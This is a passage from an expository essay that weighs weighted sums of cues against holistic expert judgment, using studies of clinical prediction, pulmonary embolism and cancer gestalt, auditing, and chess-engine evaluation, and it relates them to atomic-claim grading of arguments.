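Equal weights did better than the judges and their models in every row. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the skill lies in choosing the right cues, and that simply adding them is then enough.

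The last row is the most surprising, because in that task the truth was purely configural. Yntema and Torgerson, who designed it in 1961, gave each ellipse three values $i$, $j$ and $k$ for its size, shape and shade, and set its worth at $ij+jk+ik$. Every term is a product. To see why a sum still works, suppose that each value runs from 1 to 6 and that all combinations are equally common. Writing $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the distance of each value from its mean of 3.5 gives

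$$ij+jk+ik = 36.75 + 7(a+b+c) + (ab+bc+ac).$$

The middle term is a plain sum, and it accounts for 94% of the variance (a correlation of 0.97), while the products account for only 6%. However, the sum's errors are largest when the cues are all high or all low. An ellipse with the highest value on all three dimensions is worth 108, and the sum gives 89. An ellipse with the lowest values is worth 3, and the sum gives −16.

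Dawes also describes the only published exception he then knew of to the success of such models. Libby had bank loan officers judge from five financial ratios which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 44.4 firms correctly on average, and the linear models of their judgments 43.3. Goldberg later rescaled the ratios, whose distributions were lopsided, and found that 72% of the models then did better than the officers they modeled. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 firms correctly. This ratio is itself a combination of two numbers, although Dawes calls it the simplest possible model. A firm's debts mean little until one knows what it owns, and whoever chose the ratio had already taken that into account.

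Later research broadly confirmed the advantage of the models. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 works, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. The average correlation with the truth was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for linear models of those judges. The nonlinear term $C$ averaged 0.05, but Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in the many studies that did not report it. It averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices. It also averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or estimate the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them.

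These differences fit the idea that experts know something a sum of cues leaves out. But $C$ also rises when judges use information the researchers failed to record, which could also explain the differences. The experts were no more accurate overall. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in study design, which may have biased their estimates.

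### Useful combinations in the same profiles

If the clinicians' departures from a linear model were slightly accurate, they must have reflected some real pattern in the MMPI scores, but that pattern was hard to find. Goldberg had tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used. Only one correlated significantly with the part of the diagnosis that a linear model missed, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

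Yoav Ganzach started from the clinicians' ratings rather than their rules. Ganzach (1995), in *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, showed that a model fits the ratings better if it includes "scatter", a measure of how widely a patient's scores spread around their average. For a given average, more scatter means that some scores are more extreme. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, then tested whether scatter also helps to predict the diagnoses. He measured scatter separately for the scales linked to psychosis and those linked to neurosis, and added both measures to the best linear formula Goldberg had found.

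When Ganzach fitted the formula to about 400 other patients and tested it on Meehl's 861, the correlation with the diagnoses rose from 0.44 to 0.46. With the two groups swapped, it rose from 0.41 to 0.45. A plausible reason for the improvement is that, under the diagnostic system of the time, one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so a single extreme score could be more informative than two moderate ones. Clinicians who gave more weight to scatter in the psychosis scales tended to have a higher $C$.

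The scatter rule worked at least as well for patients diagnosed by hospital staff who had not seen the MMPI results as for other patients, which is evidence against circularity. Staff at some hospitals had seen the results before diagnosing patients, and if they shared the clinicians' habits, the rule would predict those habits and not the patients' condition.

The benefit was small, though, and greater use of scatter did not make experts more accurate. In 1997, Ganzach compared the 13 staff psychologists and 16 trainees in Meehl's group and found that the staff relied on scatter considerably more. The staff's judgments had an average correlation of 0.285 with the diagnoses, against 0.281 for the trainees. He suggested that professional training, which concentrates on illness, may teach psychologists to give too much weight to the most alarming score. He found no significant relationship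 between the diagnoses and a single measure of scatter across all the scales, although the test had little power to detect one.

How clinicians weighted the individual scales mattered far more. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, found that the clinicians as a group gave the psychosis scales 5.4 times the weight of the neurosis scales, although the psychosis scales predicted the diagnosis only 1.3 times as strongly. Some clinicians treated high neurosis scores as a sign of psychosis. Across the 29 clinicians, the weight given to the neurosis scales had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy. A weighted sum can therefore express most of what separated the good judges from the poor ones.

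These profiles give some support to both sides of the dispute. Clinicians did use a valid combination of scores, but it added little, and almost all the combinations they knew by name were useless. A grader that rewarded an argument merely for citing a pattern of scores would therefore often have rewarded a mistake.

### Interactions that explain little variance and decide a case

Brown and Solomon argued that researchers had looked for configural reasoning in the wrong way. Earlier auditing studies had searched for any interaction between cues, in tasks where nobody had explained why a good auditor would need one. Brown and Solomon chose a task in which sound practice calls for combining cues in a particular way, and they predicted the form of the interaction in advance.

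The task was to assess the risk that a company's accounts include money owed by customers who do not exist. An auditor can write to the customers to confirm what they owe, or check the sales records and later payments. Each procedure can largely substitute for the other, so doing one lowers the risk a great deal and doing both lowers it only slightly more.

Ninety-five auditors with three or four years' experience each saw 16 checklists showing which procedures the staff had completed, and rated the risk from 0 to 100. For 46 of them, the predicted interaction explained more than 4% of the variance in ratings, averaging about 13%, and in 45 of those cases it had the predicted form. With only 16 ratings per auditor, Brown and Solomon could not estimate random error separately, so they took the 4% threshold from a pilot study, and some of the interactions they counted may be noise. But noise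 would not favor the predicted pair so strongly over the next most common interaction, which appeared in only 24 auditors.

They then removed the interaction from the models of the 45 auditors, which changed the predictions by an average of 8.8 points. For the fifth of the auditors with the largest changes, the full model predicted a risk of 18 when the staff had completed both procedures, but the additive model predicted 2.5. The additive model gives the second procedure full credit for reducing risk, even though the first has already checked most of the same things. Underestimating risk is the more dangerous error in an audit, because an auditor who thinks the risk is negligible may stop looking.

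The share of variance an interaction explained was a poor guide to the size of these errors. One auditor's interaction explained only 6% of the variance, among the lowest shares of the 45, but dropping it changed the predictions by 11.5 points. Another auditor's interaction explained 18%, but dropping it changed the predictions by only 1.6 points. The harm from a wrong risk estimate depends on the absolute size of the error, which a share of variance doesn't measure because it is relative to how much the auditor's ratings vary overall.

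Brown and Solomon also pointed out that if neither of two cues ever reverses its direction, their interaction cannot explain more variance than the weaker cue explains by itself. In a balanced table of two cues, the interaction can therefore account for at most a third of the variance among the four combinations. The disease in the previous section that requires both cues reaches that limit. So even when an expert relies heavily on the combination, the interaction should explain only a low percentage of the variance in their judgments.

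The experiment measured errors in predicting what auditors would say, not errors about real accounts. Brown and Solomon chose the task because it called for configural reasoning, so the result doesn't show how common such tasks are. But the experiment does show that the low figures from earlier studies cannot settle whether experts need combinations of cues in particular cases.

### From many verdicts to one argument

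Goldberg's and Dawes's results support using weighted sums of well-chosen cues to predict outcomes across many cases. A defender of atomic-claim grading might cite them as proof that adding up separate judgments is good enough, but grading a written argument claim by claim differs from predicting outcomes in several ways.

In most of these studies, someone had split the evidence into cues beforehand, so the experiments tested how experts combine cues, not how they find them. The brokers received 11 labeled facts and the clinicians 11 scores. Dawes held that people are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. He cites a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the features they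 had coded did. Recognizing such a feature under a microscope may itself require seeing several things together.

The numbers being added also mean different things. In a model of a doctor, a slow pulse after a head injury pushes the prediction toward a scan. In a factuality score such as FActScore, the claim "the pulse is 48" earns a point just for being true. The success of weighted cues therefore gives some support to a rubric whose criteria each point toward a better or worse answer, but none to a score that counts true statements.

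A rubric that agrees well with experts on average may still fail on a single argument. For example, an auditor might write, "We confirmed the balances with customers and checked their later payments. Each check halves the risk, so together they cut it to a quarter." A grader can verify that the staff carried out both checks, and perhaps that either one alone would halve the risk. The auditor's mistake is to treat the checks as independent. An additive model that closely fits hundreds of audit ratings could make the same mistake, so its good fit would be no reason to accept this argument.

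Goldberg's linear models outperformed individual clinicians by removing inconsistency, and averaging the clinicians' ratings removed it too. The averaged ratings of the 29 clinicians, at 0.35, were more accurate than the typical clinician's model, at 0.31. An atomic-claim grader that outperforms one holistic verdict may likewise do so because its scores are less noisy, not because it reads the argument better. To tell which, researchers would need a fairer test that compares it with the average of several holistic verdicts. Averaging repeated verdicts from one language model might help less than averaging those of 29 different people, because the model's verdicts are likely to share the same mistakes.

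## How accurate clinical gestalt is against scores and rules

The clinicians in Goldberg's study worked from 11 numbers, but a doctor at the bedside also sees how a patient breathes, sits and answers questions. The doctor's overall judgment can therefore beat a tally of findings for two reasons, which most comparisons of doctors with scores don't separate. The doctor may combine the listed findings better than a sum does, which would be evidence for configural reasoning. Or the doctor may use information that isn't on the list, which shows only that the list was incomplete.

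### Suspected pulmonary embolism

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. It can kill, but its usual symptoms, breathlessness and chest pain, often have harmless causes, so doctors don't want to scan everyone who has them. Many first estimate the probability of an embolism with the Wells score, which adds up points for findings such as cancer, recent surgery, a fast pulse and signs of a clot in the leg. The revised Geneva score works similarly.

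In a study that NEJM summarized, emergency doctors in France and Belgium, some still in training, rated 1,038 patients as having a low, moderate or high probability of pulmonary embolism. Researchers later calculated the Wells and revised Geneva scores from the recorded findings. They compared the methods by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease is rated higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.81 for the doctors' gestalt ratings, 0.71 for the Wells score and 0.66 for the revised Geneva score. The doctors put 43% of patients in the low group, and 7.6% of those had a clot. The revised Geneva score put 26% in the low group, and 13.0% of those had a clot.

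The advantage disappeared in primary care. In *Ruling Out Pulmonary Embolism in Primary Care* (2016), family doctors gave 598 patients a probability from 0% to 100% and also worked out the Wells score. The AUC was 0.77 for gestalt and 0.80 for the score, a difference well within the margin of error. Each method then ruled out embolism in patients who had a low rating and a negative test for D-dimer, a blood marker that rises when the body breaks down clots. Gestalt ruled it out in 152 patients and missed two cases, while the Wells score ruled it out in 272 and missed four. With about the same error rate, the score spared many more people a hospital visit. Several studies have found that doctors tend to overestimate the risk of embolism. One of them, *Clinician Gestalt Estimate of Pretest Probability* (Kline and Stubblefield, 2013), compared doctors' estimates for 840 patients with those of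 a computerized method.

Gestalt and the Wells score look roughly equal in pooled results. In 15 studies of gestalt, doctors identified 85% of the patients with a clot (sensitivity) and correctly ruled out a clot in 51% of those without one (specificity). The Wells score had 84% sensitivity and 58% specificity with a low cutoff, and 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity with a higher one.

However, the Wells score includes gestalt. As *I Can't Find Anything Wrong* explains, it gives three points if the doctor thinks embolism is more likely than any other diagnosis, and a total above four sends the patient to hospital. Comparing gestalt with the Wells score therefore partly means comparing a judgment with the same judgment plus six findings. *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer in the Prediction of Pulmonary Embolism* tried replacing the doctor's opinion with firm criteria for rival diagnoses, but this did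 not significantly improve how well the score ranked patients.

van Maanen, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of physicians' intuitive risk estimation*, examined that one item in 20,770 patients from 16 studies. Among patients whose doctors thought embolism the most likely diagnosis, 29% had one, compared with 9% of the others. The sensitivity was 74% and the specificity 61%. The judgment also stayed useful whichever other Wells findings a patient had, roughly doubling or tripling the risk in every subgroup. If gestalt were only an informal tally of the other findings, it would predict nothing among patients who had none of them.

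This suggests that the doctors knew something the other items left out, though van Maanen and colleagues did not test how much gestalt would add to a full model. The doctors may have known something quite simple, such as that a cracked rib explained the pain. In some of the hospital studies, they had probably seen the D-dimer result before giving their opinion, which would make gestalt look more accurate than it was.

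A more detailed formula can perform well without the doctor's opinion. *Diagnostic management of acute pulmonary embolism* (van Es, Takada and colleagues, 2023) presents one built from objective findings in 28,305 patients, with an AUC of 0.87. Models that used the Wells items, including the doctor's opinion, reached 0.73 when they treated D-dimer as normal or raised, and 0.79 when they divided it into three bands. The new formula used the exact D-dimer level. It differed in other ways too, but the results suggest that reducing a measurement to a yes-or-no finding loses a good deal of information. An atomic-claim grader does the same when it turns a matter of degree into a true-or-false claim. Van Es and colleagues left out subjective items on purpose, and acknowledged that including them might have improved the formula.

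### Serious infection in children

A family doctor sees hundreds of feverish children for each one who is dangerously ill. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues asked doctors in Flanders to record two opinions on each of 3,890 children: a clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on the history and examination, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why.

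The doctors' clinical impression was reassuring for 3,369 children, six of whom were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with two of those six and with about 44 children who turned out to be fine. This gut feeling raised the estimated chance of serious infection from about 0.2% to about 4%. Its likelihood ratio was 25.5, which is very high for a clinical sign, but the estimate depends on two children and has a 95% confidence interval of 7.9 to 82.

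The study also compared two overall judgments, a doctor's unease and a doctor's clinical impression. It shows that unease can add to a doctor's assessment, but it doesn't show that unease adds to a tally of signs.

*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) tested whether clinicians' gut feeling predicted hospital admission beyond the symptoms and signs they recorded. In England, 518 clinicians assessed 8,394 children with coughs and other signs of respiratory infection, recorded dozens of symptoms and signs, and then answered whether their gut feeling was that something was wrong. Of the children who aroused that feeling, 1.8% were admitted to hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others, an odds ratio of 2.47. Adjusting for other predictors of admission, such as age, wheezing and the skin drawing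 in around the ribs, reduced the odds ratio to 1.11, so the clinicians seem mostly to have been responding to signs they had already recorded.

Several things could reconcile the two studies. The English clinicians reported a gut feeling for 20% of the children and the Flemish doctors for 3%, so many of the English clinicians probably just meant that the child was ill. Turnbull and colleagues also looked at children whose clinicians felt uneasy but rated the illness as mild, which is closer to the Flemish definition. The odds ratio was 1.26, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 4.13, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. They did not record whether parents thought the illness was unlike any the child had had before, which was the strongest contextual trigger of a doctor's unease in Flanders. If the English forms had included this, there might have been even less left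 for gut feeling to explain.

### Cancer and chest pain

*Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 12 studies of general practitioners (GPs). In the four with usable figures on later diagnoses, the pooled odds of cancer were 4.24 times as high when the GP had reported a gut feeling, though the results varied widely. The pooled figure does not show whether a rule would have done as well, but the review cites a Dutch study in which gut feelings predicted cancer better than the symptom combinations in clinical guidelines.

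Part of the association between GPs' suspicion and cancer diagnosis may arise because GPs investigate the patients they suspect more often. In a Norwegian study in the review, GPs investigated 89.5% of the patients they suspected of having cancer and 30.6% of the rest, so a cancer in a patient they did not suspect was more likely to go unnoticed during the study.

The next table compares the judgments. The percentages for the English children and for cancer are calculated from the numbers of patients in each group.

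| Judgment | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism is the most likely diagnosis (van Maanen and colleagues) | 20,770 | 74% | 61% |
| Something is wrong, although the illness looks mild (Van den Bruel and colleagues) | 3,369 | 33% | 99% |
| Something is wrong with a child who has a cough (Turnbull and colleagues) | 8,377 | 38% | 80% |
| Suspected abdominal cancer, six European countries (Friedemann Smith and colleagues) | 6,264 | 50% | 83% |
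| Suspected cancer, Norway (Friedemann Smith and colleagues) | 5,369 | 71% | 72% |

*Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* followed 1,487 patients of Spanish GPs and found a similar figure. The GPs felt a sense of alarm in 22% of consultations, and this feeling had a sensitivity of 59% for cancer found within two months.

The results in the table vary partly because doctors have different thresholds for suspecting illness. A doctor who worries about one child in five will catch more illness, and raise more false alarms, than one who worries about one in thirty. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) similarly concluded that the differences between doctors and rules probably reflect different thresholds for calling a result positive. Whether doctors or rules are preferable then depends on how the harm of a missed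 diagnosis compares with that of a needless test.

A comparison can also favor gestalt by testing it only against single pieces of the evidence it draws on. *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt* found that an emergency doctor's overall judgment was better than any of its components at identifying acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The likelihood ratio was 29 for ruling the syndrome in and 0.01 for ruling it out. But the doctors had the patient's history, heart tracing and blood test, and a simple sum of the three would probably also beat each one alone. A fairer comparison would be with the HEART score, which *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians* describes as giving zero to two points each for history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and the blood test, with a total of three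 or less treated as low risk. *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt* calls for comparisons of that kind.

### The same information for the judge and the formula

To find out whether experts combine findings better than a sum does, researchers have to give both the same findings. *Machine-learning based prediction of appendicitis for patients presenting with acute abdominal pain* came close to doing this. Three emergency doctors judged cases from the recorded history, vital signs and examination, without seeing the patients. Their AUCs were 0.89, 0.83 and 0.79. A machine-learning model reached 0.92, significantly better than two of the three. When the doctors and a second model also had laboratory results, the differences were no longer significant.

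Psychologists have collected such comparisons since the 1950s. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies in which people and formulas predicted human health or behavior. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the people were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. The judges did worse relative to the formulas when they had access to interviews with the people concerned. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of predictions by mental health professionals and found statistical methods 13% more accurate in their most rigorous set of studies.

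These averages include many tasks unlike bedside diagnosis, and a formula that is more accurate than the average clinician may still be less accurate than the best clinician. But the averages are evidence against the idea that experts generally extract a great deal from combinations of listed cues. If experts did, they should have been more accurate than the formulas more often, as they were with embolism in the French and Belgian emergency departments, where the doctors could also see the patients.

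Paul Meehl, who did more than anyone to establish the case for formulas, also supplied the best-known exception to it. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the equation. The broken leg interacts with every other cue because it cancels their effects. For example, it no longer matters how much the professor likes films. Few people in any data set have a fresh fracture, so no statistical procedure would have found a weight for it.

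"The professor has broken a leg" is still an excellent atomic claim, because a splitter would keep it and a checker could confirm it. But as with claim 7 in the cyclist's note, equal weighting counts it no more than any other claim, even though it should settle the matter.

Meehl did not mean the example to justify overruling formulas in general. A broken leg is easy to verify, and it almost certainly keeps a person from going to the movies. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, and so overturn more correct predictions than incorrect ones. The Flemish doctors' unease was also wrong more often than right, with 44 false alarms and two correct ones, although a false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a second examination.

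### How much interactions add to clinical formulas

The comparisons so far are between people's judgments and sums of findings. Another test compares two kinds of formula. Logistic regression, the standard method in medicine, adds up weighted findings on the log-odds scale and includes an interaction between findings only if someone specifies it. Many machine-learning methods find interactions themselves. A decision tree, for example, can use blood pressure only for patients with a slow pulse. If combinations of findings carried a lot of extra information, these methods should predict much better than logistic regression.

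Machine learning mostly doesn't outperform logistic regression in clinical prediction. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies in *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning over Logistic Regression for Clinical Prediction Models*. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. Machine learning did better in the other 137, which had methodological flaws that could have favored it. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* describes the review's evidence for machine learning as inconclusive and also reports widespread weaknesses in cancer models, including samples that were too small.

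Newer results are similar. In *Development of a Predictive Model for Identifying High-Risk Older Adults*, a logistic regression without interaction terms had an AUC of 0.748 for patients in an emergency department, and three machine-learning systems had between 0.751 and 0.755. The hospital adopted the regression. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of stroke models, found an average AUC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning, but the machine-learning results ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, logistic regression narrowly did best. In contrast, *Predictive Model for Managing the Clinical Risk of Emergency Department Patients*, a review of a small number of studies, found that gradient boosting,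 which adds up many small decision trees, beat logistic regression.

Medical findings may interact more often than statistical methods detect. A method can miss a real interaction if the data contain too few examples of it, and the AUC, like the share of variance in the audit experiment, can hide large errors in a few cases.

These data sets also consist of findings that someone has already identified and named. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* argues that neither machine learning nor logistic regression is always best for such tabular data, but that machine learning is clearly superior for medical images and free text. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing, so a method must combine pixels to be useful. Once a radiologist has combined them into "irregular shadow, two centimeters", adding up findings can accomplish much of the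 remaining analysis. For an atomic-claim grader, splitting the text into claims is therefore riskier than adding up their scores. Adding may work quite well if the splitter keeps claims at the level of "irregular shadow", but breaking them down further undoes the combining that gave them their meaning.

Doctors already use the interaction between age and D-dimer. D-dimer rises with age even in people without clots, so a moderately high result is weaker evidence of a clot in an old patient. The usual cutoff is 500 micrograms per liter up to age 50. After that, the age-adjusted cutoff is ten times the patient's age. A result of 700 is abnormal at 40 but normal at 80, when the cutoff is 800. Van Es and colleagues included the interaction in their formula and thought it might partly explain why the formula performed well in different groups of patients.

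A checker that receives only the claim "a D-dimer of 700 is raised" can't give a correct verdict, because the answer depends on a fact in another claim. Combining the two facts is easy, however. For patients over 50, the rule for a raised result is

$$D>10\times\text{age}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \log D-\log(\text{age})>\log 10.$$

The age-adjusted D-dimer rule is a weighted sum with a cutoff on a logarithmic scale. A rubric can cover it in one line, "compares the D-dimer with the cutoff for the patient's age", because doctors have already discovered how age and D-dimer interact and agreed on the cutoffs.

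### Sound verdicts and poor reasons

All of these studies scored verdicts against what later happened to the patient. A grader of written reasoning sees only the reasons, and their quality may not match the accuracy of the verdict.

GPs' gut feelings about cancer are a good example of a useful verdict with little written evidence to support it. In the studies that Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed, GPs described reacting to a change in how a familiar patient sat or spoke, or to skin of "a magnolia colour", and some struggled to say what a gut feeling was. Such cues rarely reach the medical record. Some specialists had rejected referrals based on a gut feeling because they lacked clinical evidence, and some GPs left the feeling out of their letters. *GPs' use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk* (Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), an interview study of 19 GPs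 in Oxfordshire, notes that the profession does not regard a gut feeling as a legitimate reason for a cancer referral.

Pressure of this kind can change what doctors write without changing how they decide. The 2020 review cites a report by NHS England and two cancer charities suggesting that GPs use risk calculators to help "legitimise" urgent referrals based on gut feelings. A GP who did this could send a letter containing accurate, checkable claims about symptoms and a risk score, none of which had prompted the referral. An atomic-claim grader would score this letter higher than one that said "I have known him for twenty years and he looks wrong to me", even though the second is a more honest account of the GP's reasoning.

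Asking doctors for fuller reasons would recover only part of what is missing. When Van den Bruel and colleagues tried to predict the Flemish doctors' gut feelings from the features on the forms, their models explained only about a third of the variation. Some of the rest is surely noise. The researchers also suspected that doctors react to contradictions between the history, the examination and the child's appearance. That would be configural reasoning, much like that of the cyclist's doctor, and a doctor who noticed the contradiction could write it down.

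Crediting every confident verdict would be no better. The English clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who gave them a gut feeling and to 26% of the others, yet the feeling added little to the recorded signs in predicting admission. Seniority is also an unreliable guide to whose gut feelings are accurate. In the Dutch cancer study, 43% of patients referred on a gut feeling by GPs with more than 15 years' experience had cancer, compared with 26% of those referred by less experienced GPs. But in Flanders, experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than those of less experienced doctors.

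The Wells score counts the doctor's verdict as one more finding, worth three points, whether or not the doctor can explain it. A grader could likewise include an overall judgment as a single item in a sum. But that item's weight has to come from outcomes, such as the 29% and 9% that van Maanen and colleagues found, because a written explanation doesn't show how often its author has been right.

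## Chess positions: pattern judgment against summed features

Chess is a good place to compare a sum of separately scored features with a judgment of the whole position. Players find out by the end of the game whether a judgment was right, whereas a doctor may wait weeks or never find out. Programmers can also test two ways of judging positions against each other over tens of thousands of games.

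### What a master sees in five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think. Masters considered about as many moves and looked about as far ahead as weaker players, but they considered better moves. They were also strikingly better at remembering positions. After seeing an unfamiliar position for five seconds or less, masters could put 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on the right squares.

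Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. On positions from real games with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers arranged the pieces at random, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. The master complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of a position in the middle of an exchange. On nine quieter positions, his score rose from 62% to 81%, the amateur's from 34% to 49% and the beginner's from 18% to 33%.

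Chase and Simon concluded that strong players recognize familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and remember each group as one item. They identified the groups by timing the gap between placing one piece and the next, and treated a pause of more than two seconds as a boundary. Pieces within a group usually defended each other, stood side by side or shared a color. The master's first group held 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. More than three quarters of the master's groups were of three stock types, such as a chain of pawns or a king sheltered in the corner by its defenders.

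The original chunking theory needed some correction. If everyone can hold the same number of chunks, the three players should have recalled equally many, but the master recalled 7.7 chunks per position and the others 5.7 and 5.3. In later experiments, strong players did remember random positions better than weak ones, probably because even a random board contains a few familiar patterns. Newer versions of the theory add larger stored patterns with gaps for details that vary. Mirroring a position also makes it harder to recall, so a chunk seems to be a pattern in a particular place on the board.

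These experiments measured memory rather than the quality of judgment, but they suggest that a master sees the board in groups, usually of several pieces each. A splitter that kept these groups whole could still lose the relation between an attack and its target, because the master often grouped pieces converging on the enemy king but rarely included the pieces under attack.

### A rubric for chess positions

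A chess engine is a program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. As the Chessprogramming wiki explains, an engine that could see to the end of every game would need only three scores, for a win, a draw and a loss. Since it can't, it has to estimate. For decades, programmers wrote the estimate by hand, much like a weighted rubric:

$$V=\sum_i w_i\,(\text{White's feature}_i-\text{Black's feature}_i).$$

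The most important feature is material, which players usually count as nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. Notes from the University of Vermont list further terms in Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, for pieces on good squares, the arrangement of pawns, mobility and threats. The pawn terms cover features such as isolated pawns and pawns that support each other, according to Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2*. Programmers could also fit the weights to data. *DT eval tune* describes how the Deep Thought engine's team did this in 1988 using least squares.

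A plain sum wasn't enough, so programmers added interactions. Two bishops are worth more than twice one bishop, because each can reach only squares of one color. *Value of pieces* describes a whole set of such terms in Stockfish, with scores for pairs of pieces on the same side and on opposite sides. King safety needed another kind. In late versions of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, a knight attacking the squares around the enemy king counted 76 toward the danger and a bishop 46, and the program multiplied the attackers' total by the number of attackers. A knight and a bishop together therefore counted

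$$2\times(76+46)=244,$$

which is twice the sum of their separate contributions. As with a rubric, the programmers had to think of each combination first.

### A winning move with every count against it

In 1858 the American master Paul Morphy played White against a duke and a count in a box at the Paris opera. After 15 moves, Morphy had a queen, a rook, a bishop and seven pawns, worth 24 points. His opponents had a queen, a rook, a bishop, a knight and five pawns, worth 25. Morphy then moved his queen to b8, a square on Black's back row. A grader could check these claims about the move:

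1. White was already a point behind.
2. The queen captures nothing on b8.
3. Black's knight can take the queen.
4. White will then have only a rook and a bishop against a queen, a rook, a bishop and a knight.
5. White will be ten points behind.

All five are true, and each counts against the move. But taking the queen is Black's only legal reply, and it moves the knight out of the way of White's rook. The rook then advances to d8, next to the king, and gives checkmate. The king can't take the rook because White's bishop guards it. The same bishop covers one escape square, the rook covers another, and Black's own pawn and bishop occupy the other two. White's bishop counts three points wherever it stands, but if it stood elsewhere, the king could take the rook and White would be lost.

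"White can force checkmate in two moves" is also a checkable claim, and it overrides the rest, as the professor's broken leg does. Even an engine that counted only material would find Morphy's move, because it would play out the queen move, the capture and the rook move and reach the checkmate. Looking ahead makes up for much of what a sum leaves out. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined a vast search with a hand-written evaluation that its designers call complex (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). A grader that checks each claim separately has no comparable way of looking ahead.

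### Learning the combinations

Programmers can compare two ways of scoring positions by keeping the search and changing only the evaluation. Stockfish's developers did this when they added an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) on August 6, 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network's inputs are basic, essentially which piece stands on which square, and that it learned from the engine's own scores for millions of positions. A typical move changes only a few inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation and reuse the rest.

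Such a network still does a lot of adding, but it applies a threshold to the sums and then adds the results. For two features that are each 0 or 1,

$$\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1)=x_1x_2.$$

The left side is a sum with a threshold, and the right side is the interaction term from the additive model's algebra. A network has many such units and adjusts their weights during training, so it can learn combinations that no programmer listed.

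In 60,000 fast games against the version with the hand-written evaluation, the new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a gain of 93 points on the Elo scale, which converts a rating difference $d$ into an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

or 63% here, counting a draw as half a win. With more processing power and twice the time, the gain over 40,000 games was 89 points. The network was also slow. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, it roughly halved the speed of the search, so its judgments were good enough to make up for examining far fewer positions.

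Not all of that gain came from interactions. The old evaluation already contained many, and the network may also have had better weights. An earlier program that used a plain weighted sum gained 500 rating points in 308 internet games by learning its weights. According to documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, the gap between Stockfish's two evaluations later widened to about 250 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 81% for the stronger one.

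Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written evaluation on July 11, 2023, according to the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023). It made up about a quarter of the program's code, and removing it weakened the engine by only about two Elo points. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that the engine by then used the old evaluation only where a difference in material had almost decided the game, and there its speed mattered more than its errors. The small loss therefore doesn't show that the two evaluations were nearly equal. Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release to rely entirely on neural networks.

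Some hand-picked relations have since returned. The network in Stockfish 18, released in 2026, also receives inputs that show which pieces are under threat. The release is up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17, though its search also improved. Even a system that can learn combinations may benefit when an expert supplies a few.

### Playing without looking ahead

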